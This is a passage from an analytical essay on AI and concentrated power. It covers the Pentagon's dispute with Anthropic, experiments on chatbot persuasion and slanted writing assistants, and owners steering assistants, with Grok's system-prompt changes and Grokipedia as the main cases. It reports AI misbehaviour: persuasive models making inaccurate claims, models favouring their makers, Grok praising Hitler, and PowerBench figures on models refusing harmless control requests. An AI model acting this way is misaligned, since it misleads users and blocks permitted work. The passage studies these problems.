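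The California court's injunction still blocks the wider bans, but the appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its contracts, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

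### Who was coercing whom?

Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for the risks of concentrated power. They worry that whoever controls the AI systems that governments depend on could dictate terms to those governments, and that someone with privileged access to the AI inside a government could overwhelm the checks on abuse of power. The dispute could be an early sign of either danger.

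On one reading, a private company tried to limit what an elected government could lawfully do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military cannot plan with confidence if a vendor it relies on reserves control over lawful uses. For example, Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its two prohibitions, but Michael said in a sworn statement that the Pentagon would have had to telephone the company in real time to get one. Voters who can remove a president for misusing surveillance have no say over Anthropic's usage policy.

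On the other reading, the government used its power to punish a supplier for disagreeing with it. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government could simply stop buying Claude if the model did not meet its needs. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Instead, the government threatened Anthropic's dealings with companies that had nothing to do with the disputed uses. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full ban would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

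The second reading fits the government's conduct better, at least for the wider bans. Disliking a supplier's terms is an ordinary reason to drop it, and nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. But that reason cannot explain a ban on unrelated business, and the California court found that no law authorized such a ban. The narrower exclusion that the appeals court upheld is easier to defend as a procurement decision, although the Pentagon could have changed vendors without it.

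Anthropic did not capture the Pentagon, which never gave way, and it would be odd to say that a ban on mass surveillance of Americans serves a narrow interest. The case matters more for its effect on other suppliers. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government may now be able to use the law against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A company that wants federal work therefore has a reason to accept whatever the government says is lawful, which would make it less likely to object if officials abused its AI system.

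### Can a government simply go elsewhere?

People often answer worries about dependence by saying that a state can always buy from another supplier, requisition what it needs or change the law. The Pentagon took the first option, and Michael told reporters that by 10 September 2026 it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Claude. It expected to finish by the end of the month, about seven months after the move began. Michael also claimed that military users liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, faster than both, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

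Several things made this move easier than a future one might be. Other companies had comparable models ready. The Pentagon replaced the model inside its Maven intelligence system but kept the rest of the software, which Palantir supplies. Its use of AI was also still limited in places. One official told Vincent that staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their email on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform. The official could do four hours of government work in 20 minutes at home, using a personal Claude subscription. An organisation that had handed whole procedures to agents would have far more to rebuild if it switched models.

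A government has less freedom to change suppliers when one company offers something no rival can match. The Pentagon also still needed Anthropic while expelling it as a supplier. It used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after talks with the company had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April, while the government was still defending the supply chain risk designation in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding security flaws in software. The National Security Agency and NASA were already deploying Mythos, according to press reports at the time.

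Changing suppliers did little to make AI advice easier to judge. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so worries about hidden biases apply to ChatGPT and Grok too. The Pentagon had kept some ability to check models itself. Before approving a new version of Claude, the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested it on prompts that resembled real work and compared its answers with those of people and earlier models. Michael's memo warned of hidden biases, but the government never explained why these tests would miss them.

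The government never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether the act can force an AI company to drop its restrictions. Even if the government succeeded in requisitioning a model, that might help only for a while. It could keep running its copy, but Claude cannot be patched like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, so the government would soon need the company's staff as well as its model.

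Congress could settle the original disagreement and leave less to contracts by deciding what surveillance and which autonomous weapons to allow, but it has not done so. The Pentagon relied instead on procurement laws from 2010 and 2018. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the appeals court turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

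The Pentagon and Anthropic could each manage without the other. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, although the California injunction had protected it from the broadest ban. The Pentagon is one of the world's largest customers, and rival AI companies wanted its business. A city council or a small country would have fewer engineers to manage a switch to another supplier and fewer companies competing to help.

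Britain falls between these extremes. In 2025 its government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services. These are not legally binding, so ministers can abandon them more easily than they could a large working system. In 2023 NHS England, which runs England's health service, gave Palantir a seven-year contract worth up to £330 million for a platform that connects hospitals' data. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a defence-technology newsletter, Britain is keeping the company even though hospitals say they do not use the platform. If so, the reason cannot be that hospitals rely on the software. Ministers may expect more hospitals to adopt it, or they may not want to write off what they have already spent.

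## How much can AI systems change what people believe?

An actor that can change what voters and officials believe has less need to lobby them or sell them software they depend on. In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay he labelled speculative, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that AI could shift power in this way well before any system was as generally capable as a person. He described tools that would test which messages work on whom, choose what people see in their news feeds, coach human persuaders, or use a chatbot to talk people towards a conclusion. Most of these already existed in a weak form. He expected groups with more money and data to build better tools, win more followers and so collect more data, until fewer and stronger ideologies remained.

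However, Kokotajlo thought progress would probably be "gradual and slow" and that defences would improve too. He expected society to become somewhat, but not drastically, worse at reasoning collectively. Even a small decline worried him, because it would make other problems harder to notice and solve. In 2020 there was little evidence to test these guesses against. Researchers have since measured how much chatbots can change the opinions of tens of thousands of people.

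### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, chatted with a model instructed to change their minds on one of 707 issues, and then rated the statements again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. On average across versions of the experiment, participants moved by 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation.

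Larger models were more persuasive, but ten times as much training compute added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Tailoring arguments to a participant's politics, age and other details added less than half a point on average, far less than many people had feared. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values worked worse than the plain instruction.

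Hackenburg and colleagues also built a program that predicted which reply would change a person's mind most. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. A group with modest computing power could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a frontier developer's permission. Data may be harder to get, because the researchers trained their program on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how much each person's views had changed. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect many more by surveying some of them.

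In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The candidate the chatbot argued for gained an average of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. They compare this with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose, because a person can rate a candidate three points higher and still vote for the other one.

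The chatbots had more effect on opponents than on supporters. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and opposition voters moved by up to 10 points in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. About one in ten Canadian and Polish respondents changed how they said they would vote. Americans' views of Harris and Trump were probably firmer than most people's views on less familiar choices. In Massachusetts, a chatbot shifted opinion by more than 10 points on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

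An earlier study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message written by a language model. The result on tailoring matches the British experiments, but in those experiments conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model. The British experiments were much larger, so their estimate deserves more weight, but the advantage of conversation may depend on how much the chatbot can say.

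### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

None of this shows whether AI persuades better than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly matching British participants with either an AI model or a human persuader for a text conversation about one of ten policies. Participants did not know which they were talking to. The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 fundraising or campaigning conversations in their careers.

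| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI models that had beaten them, read the models' instructions, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by only one point, which could have been chance.

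AI models lost their lead over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held them to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally, the models' replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, the models did just as well as the debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. The AI advantage therefore seems to come mainly from volume, and it might shrink in speech or on a platform where nobody reads long messages. The rules also held the debaters back somewhat, because they could not paste in prepared answers.

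The same team tested whether AI could change behaviour as well as opinions. Canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. These donations are stronger evidence than survey answers because the money was real, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than changing one's vote.

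### Persuasion and accuracy

Telling a model to argue with facts made its claims less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, human and AI fact-checkers found 81 per cent of the models' claims broadly accurate. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to use information. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined every feature that increased persuasion, they estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of claims inaccurate.

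Lies do not seem to be more persuasive than the truth. Instructing a model to make things up gave it no persuasive advantage, and David Rand, an author of both December 2025 papers, made the same point in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A more likely explanation for the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is that a model asked for 25 supporting facts runs out of good ones and adds bad ones. The trade-off is also not inevitable. When the researchers trained models to imitate persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points while persuasiveness stayed the same.

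Audiences do little to punish errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied. False claims left people feeling they had learned something just as often as true ones did. Persuaders therefore gain little from being honest, and accuracy depends on whoever builds and deploys the model. Instructing a model to be accurate may not be enough either. Vargiu and Nai report that the models in the voter experiments had instructions to stick to facts, yet those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

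### Writing assistants that lean one way

AI can also change people's views without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some were given a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one answer. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts, as rated by independent judges, and also shifted their own views, as measured by a survey afterwards.

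*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, confirmed the effect in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. An AI assistant suggested slanted sentence completions as people wrote about issues such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. The writers' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent this. The suggestions also shifted attitudes more than reading ready-written arguments did. The researchers' explanation is that users were in effect writing the biased views themselves, which earlier psychological research had found can change what a person thinks.

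*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study based on interviews and observation, may explain why writers do not resist an AI assistant's influence. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. Someone writing about standardised tests might agree with three suggested points about fairness and never think about cost. Every suggestion could be true, leaving a fact-checker nothing to correct. Newspapers influence the public in a similar way by deciding which issues to cover.

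Hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), so even a weak effect on their beliefs could matter. But the experimenters gave their assistants an opinion on the question people were writing about. Someone who uses an ordinary assistant to shorten an email is exposed to far less of this influence. The experimenters also surveyed people right after they wrote, when any effect would be strongest.

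### From one conversation to a whole population

In an experiment, everyone in the treatment group gets the message, usually because someone is paying them to read it. Outside, most people never see it, and many who do will have forgotten it by the time they vote. A rough estimate of the effect on a whole population is

average shift = effect on each person reached × share of people reached × share of the effect that lasts

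Suppose a campaign's chatbot reaches 5 per cent of adults and moves them by 10 points, and half of that effect lasts until election day. The average shift across all adults is then 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 points. That could decide a very close election but few others.

Assuming that half of the effect lasts is generous. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and about a third remained in the American voter experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. If a campaign reached 5 per cent of adults that long before an election, the remaining shift, averaged across all adults, would be about 0.1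 points.

In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin argues that the number of people a message reaches varies even more than its persuasiveness. This applies strongly to chatbots because people have to agree to a conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen and colleagues simulated campaigns and included the cost of getting voters to take part. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But a campaign can easily buy more traditional advertising, whereas it might not find enough voters willing to talk to its chatbot.

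An assistant that people already consult every day would not have this problem. It could reach half the adult population without advertising, and its influence might build up over many small contacts instead of fading after one. Suppose one answer a week touches on a political issue and moves the user by 0.2 points, a fiftieth of the campaign chatbot's effect. If 80 per cent of the accumulated shift survives from one week to the next, the total approaches 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 1 point.

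| | Campaign chatbot | Everyday assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one contact | 10 points | 0.2 points |
| Number of contacts | one | one a week |
| What happens over time | half the effect lasts | shifts build up to 1 point |
| Share of adults reached | 5% | 50% |
| Average shift across the population | 0.25 points | 0.5 points |

All these inputs are assumptions except the weekly survival rate, which roughly matches the one-month results if the effect fades steadily. The answer is sensitive to that rate. The population would move by 0.2 points if only half the shift survived each week, and by 1 point if 90 per cent survived.

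The larger uncertainty is whether repeated small shifts add up at all. A tenth answer may move someone less than the first did, or annoy them. Researchers at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People who trusted scientific authority became more supportive of climate measures, while those who distrusted it found the messages exhausting and became less supportive. Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversations with AI to future work, so we don't yet know how much everyday use changes people's beliefs over time.

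The estimate also assumes that everyone's assistant leans in the same direction. If two equally popular assistants leaned in opposite directions, the average shift would be zero, although their users' beliefs would diverge. A firm or group trying to capture an institution would need the assistants used by most of the market to lean in its favour, or control of the assistant that a particular group relied on.

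### Rival messages and limited attention

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that these effects will give anyone lasting power. People choose what they read, and those who most dislike a party are the least likely to talk to its chatbot. Participants in the expert comparison typically spent 14 minutes in text conversation, and few people would do that unpaid for a local tax proposal. The persuaders were also strangers, and a friend or family doctor might do better than either a debater or an AI system.

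Opponents can use the same tools. In the American voter experiment, pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters towards Trump, and pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters towards Harris. Two campaigns that reached the same voters with equally good chatbots would largely cancel each other out. The cheap methods that made a small open-weight model persuasive also make it harder for one side to keep an advantage. Small charities and activist groups that cannot afford professional canvassers might gain the most. But the effects cancel only if both sides can reach the same people, and a company that supplies both campaigns could still decide which positions its model can be used to promote.

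Wariness of AI may protect people from persuasion less than sceptics hope. According to Nature Asia (2025), people in the American voter experiment knew that the model would try to persuade them, and it still succeeded. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The midterm exit poll showed that many American voters distrust AI, but people who dislike the technology may still accept a useful answer from it.

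The objections about choice and attention are strong for campaign chatbots but much weaker for assistants. Someone who asks an assistant to explain a ballot measure has chosen to read the answer and is paying attention. Rival campaigns may have no chance to reply in the same conversation. Everyday assistants are therefore the more serious concern for gradual capture, even though the dramatic experimental results come from chatbots built to win arguments.

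Population averages can also be a poor guide when the target is an institution. An actor that wants a favourable rule may need to convince only a committee or the few officials who draft it. These people probably know the subject better than most participants in these experiments did, which should offer some protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The difference is modest, but none of the participants had an official's responsibility for the decision or colleagues ready to challenge a bad argument.

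### Evidence from elections

Political campaigns already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and some now reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite press reports and a case study about a Wisconsin Supreme Court election for this, and add that covert influence operations reportedly do the same. These reports are evidence that campaigns find the tools worth trying, but much weaker evidence that the tools change election results, since a campaign that used AI and won might have won without it.

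A campaign could measure the effect of its AI texting by randomly leaving some voters off the list and comparing the two groups afterwards. Public records in many American states show who voted, so measuring turnout would be fairly easy. Measuring persuasion would be harder because ballots are secret. The campaign would have to survey both groups, and voters who enjoyed the conversation might be more willing to answer.

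In 2025 Chen and colleagues judged that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democracies, because too few voters would encounter them, but expected the risk to grow as more people used them. They based this on simulations with real-world costs, which resemble an election more than a survey experiment does but still depend on assumptions about whom a campaign can reach. Outsiders can study everyday assistants by paying volunteers to use a slanted version for several months. Only the company that runs an assistant can randomly vary the answers its ordinary users receive, and it would need their consent to do so ethically.

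## Who controls what AI systems tell their users?

The company that runs an everyday assistant can change its answers at several points. Suppose a user asks whether their city should tax data centres. The company's choice of training texts determines which arguments the model has been trained on. Later in training, people or other models rate its answers, and those ratings could make it more likely to call such taxes harmful. Many companies also write rules for the model's behaviour and train it to follow them. When the user asks the question, the company can use the system prompt to instruct the model to distrust certain views. If the model searches the web first, the company influences which sites it finds and in what order.

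| Point of control | What an owner could do | What an outsider could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out some texts or repeat others | A change in answers, but rarely its cause, because few companies publish their data |
| Feedback during training | Reward answers that lean one way | A change in answers, but not the ratings behind it |
| Written behaviour rules | Tell the model what to avoid or favour | Changes to published rules, but not whether training followed them |
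| System prompt | Give instructions that apply to every user at once | Often the wording, if the company publishes it or the model repeats it |
| Sources used in search | Exclude or favour certain sites | Which sites the model cites; repeated tests may reveal missing ones |
| Ranking | Move some items up and others down | Little from one account; researchers need feeds from many users |

Anyone can ask an assistant the same questions every week and record how its answers change. Finding out why they changed is harder, as the history of Grok shows.

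### What happened to Grok

Users of Elon Musk's social network X can ask xAI's chatbot Grok questions in public by tagging it in a post. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said an employee had added it without Musk's involvement, and the company removed it. But The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men in tests that April, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. xAI may have retrained the model, or Grok may have found different sources, but outsiders could not tell which.

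On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, animals or taxes. Musk had been promoting the unfounded claim that such a genocide was taking place. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. It promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

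The published prompts made the next change easier to follow. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. xAI blamed an update to code that ran before a question reached the model, although the new wording seems an obvious cause. The update was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Nobody outside xAI could inspect that code when the posts appeared.

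The New York Times tested how much the system prompt alone affected Grok's answers. Its reporters asked 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under prompts that xAI had used at different times. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it said the left had been more violent. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that a version xAI sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more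 neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

This test is good evidence that a few sentences in a prompt can shift a model's politics, because the reporters changed the prompt and kept the questions the same. It also shows that the method is imprecise. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes Musk complaining that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He planned to choose the next model's training data more carefully. If that works, an owner would need fewer instructions in the prompt, so outsiders would have less to read there.

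Some changes to Grok closely matched Musk's opinions. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". WUSF (2025) reports that the answer became low fertility rates, a concern he often raises.

Grok 4, released in July 2025, sometimes consulted Elon Musk's views without being told to. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Willison found nothing about Musk in the system prompt. His best guess, in Willison (2025), *Grok*, was that Grok looked up Musk's views because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much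 the same explanation and added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the beliefs of Musk or the company.

If that explanation is right, an owner's opinions can reach users without anyone choosing to put them there. An outsider who read only the system prompt would have missed the influence. Users noticed it because Grok displayed its searches.

People caught all these incidents quickly because Grok's answers were public and often bizarre. A prompt that made Grok slightly less likely to mention arguments for taxing AI companies would have produced no striking screenshots and might have stayed in place for months.

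### Grokipedia

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, which Musk presented as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. It borrowed heavily from Wikipedia, but its articles were longer and its standards for sources were looser. Some articles cited conversations with Grok, according to *What did Elon change?* (2025).

Two studies of politicians' biographies find that Grokipedia leans differently from Wikipedia, though their findings differ on how. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four AI models to judge pairs of articles about 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated 39 per cent of the Grokipedia articles as biased, compared with 30 per cent of the Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia's favoured socially liberal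 ones. All four models rated Grokipedia less neutral overall, including Grok, which is made by xAI, the company behind Grokipedia, though Grok's ratings showed the smallest difference.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Grokipedia's biographies of politicians with Wikipedia's, using a program that estimates from each sentence whether its author supports conservatives or liberals. For example, Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia begins the same sentence by calling him a "longstanding pro-life advocate". When Koch and Posztos compared the articles with politicians' voting records, they found that Grokipedia's read as more liberal than Wikipedia's for the most liberal politicians and more conservative for the most conservative. The party figures alone look like favouritism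 towards one party, because Grokipedia's biographies read as more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89 per cent of Republicans but only 53 per cent of Democrats.

Koch and Posztos also tested whether Grokipedia served its owner's political interests. In races where Musk's super PAC had spent at least $100,000, Republicans' biographies shifted to the right by 0.172 on the researchers' scale. In similarly contested races without his money, they shifted by 0.156. The difference could easily be due to chance, but with only 58 candidates, the comparison could have missed a small effect. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, which would not require any plan by Musk. Their program also cannot fully distinguish text that takes sides from text that describes a politician's views.

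Readers have little power to correct either kind of bias. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages and found that by August nobody had accepted or rejected a suggested edit for more than three months, with about 13,000 suggestions waiting. Grokipedia had also relabelled many accepted edits as rejected, so its public log was no longer a reliable record. On Wikipedia, anyone can see who changed a sentence and dispute the change.

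Grokipedia had an estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026, far fewer than Wikipedia, but other companies' AI assistants also cite it. In one analysis, AI answers cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, and Wikipedia about 25 million times. The choices of Grokipedia's owner can therefore reach people who have never used that owner's products.

### The order of posts on X

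The way a platform ranks posts can influence people even when other users write all the posts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 4,965 American users of X in the summer of 2023. They paid each participant to use one of two feeds for about seven weeks. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The default algorithmic feed reorders those posts and adds others.

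People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several issues than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasised, such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalties did not change. The algorithmic feed promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media.

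Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the algorithm had led some users to follow conservative activists, and those activists' posts still appeared after the users returned to the chronological feed. This may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effect.

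The experiment is stronger evidence than most because the researchers assigned feeds at random and did not need X's permission. But the effects come from about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, and they may differ from the three-quarters of participants who already used the default. The study also does not show that Musk chose the slant. Earlier research found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, long before he bought the company, also favoured right-wing content. The lack of a reversal matters more for capture than who designed the feed, because a regulator who ordered X to change its algorithm might not undo the effects the algorithm had already had.

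### Do models favour the companies that make them?

Grok is an unusually visible case, so researchers have also looked for milder versions in other models. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) asked a range of models, in each of the six official languages of the United Nations, to describe prominent political figures. The moral judgements in the answers differed between models from different regions, and also between American models. These judgements appeared to reflect the views of each model's creators. This does not establish that the companies intended the effect, because their staff could pass on their own assumptions through hundreds of small choices about data and ratings.

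A company's commercial interests are easier to define than its ideology. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) gave models news stories about AI companies and measured whether they treated their own maker more gently. A model scores 1 if it is always favourable to its maker and always unfavourable to others, 0 if it treats them alike, and −1 if it does the reverse. Some systems played down their maker's controversies more than other companies'.

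*Value Leakage* (2026) found no such favouritism in several leading models. Each model read a post with a company's name attached, then estimated how likely language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, by 2035. The researchers varied the company named. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same estimate whether or not the company was OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an estimate about 4 per cent lower when the company was Google. There is less to gain from favouritism in a technology forecast than in a response about a scandal, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

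Some of a model's bias toward its maker may come simply from being told who made it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers added one line to the system prompt that gave the model either its true identity or a competitor's. Models favored the company that matched the identity they were given, even when both the company and the model were invented. This fits Willison's explanation of Grok 4. Researchers who test a model without its usual system prompt could therefore miss a bias that ordinary users encounter.

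### Whom do models help to gain power?

An assistant can also affect who holds power by helping some users more than others. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 models, half American and half Chinese, refused requests that would shift power. Some users wanted to gain power at nobody's expense. Others wanted to reduce someone else's power or take it for themselves, such as an employee seeking a promotion that would displace their boss. None of these requests mentioned illegal or harmful methods. The study also included control requests that shifted no power but that a cautious model might still refuse.

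On average, the models refused 3 per cent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 15 per cent of requests to reduce someone else's power and 24 per cent of requests to take it. They refused 20 per cent of the control requests. They refused 41 per cent of requests to take power from a whole society, compared with 14 per cent when the target was one person. They refused users who were already dominant slightly more often than newcomers. These refusals would make models a mild obstacle to capture, but average refusal rates ranged from about 1 to 35 per cent across models, so a user could switch to one that refuses less often.

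Martorell and colleagues then changed only who was asking.

- **Nationality:** The odds of a refusal were about 16 per cent lower when a foreign user wanted to take power from an American than when an American wanted to take it from a foreigner. But models were slightly more willing to help Americans when nobody would lose power. Chinese and American models showed the same pattern, which counts against the idea that developers favour their own country.
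- **AI agents:** Models refused agents more often than people, with roughly twice the odds on requests that shifted power. An agent could avoid this by posing as a person.
- **Language:** Each model refused more in some languages than in others, but the favoured languages differed from model to model, so the biases mostly cancelled out.

In PowerBench, nationality had little effect on refusals. Rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between the American and Chinese sides, including their allies. The models answered only once, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so a persistent user might get more help. PowerBench also tests models as customers get them, which is a larger limitation for studying capture because a developer could give its own staff a version trained to refuse less.

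### Search answers and publishers

An assistant's owner can also act as a gatekeeper between readers and journalists. In 2025, 7 per cent of people in the Reuters Institute's survey of 48 countries and territories used AI chatbots for news each week, as did 15 per cent of those under 25. Many more read AI answers without choosing to use a chatbot, because Google puts AI summaries above its search results.

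These summaries seem to reduce visits to the original sources. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary only 1 per cent of the time. Google called the method flawed and said that the total clicks it sent to websites were fairly stable. The comparison could indeed overstate the effect, since people who ask simple questions may get summaries more often and would have clicked less anyway.

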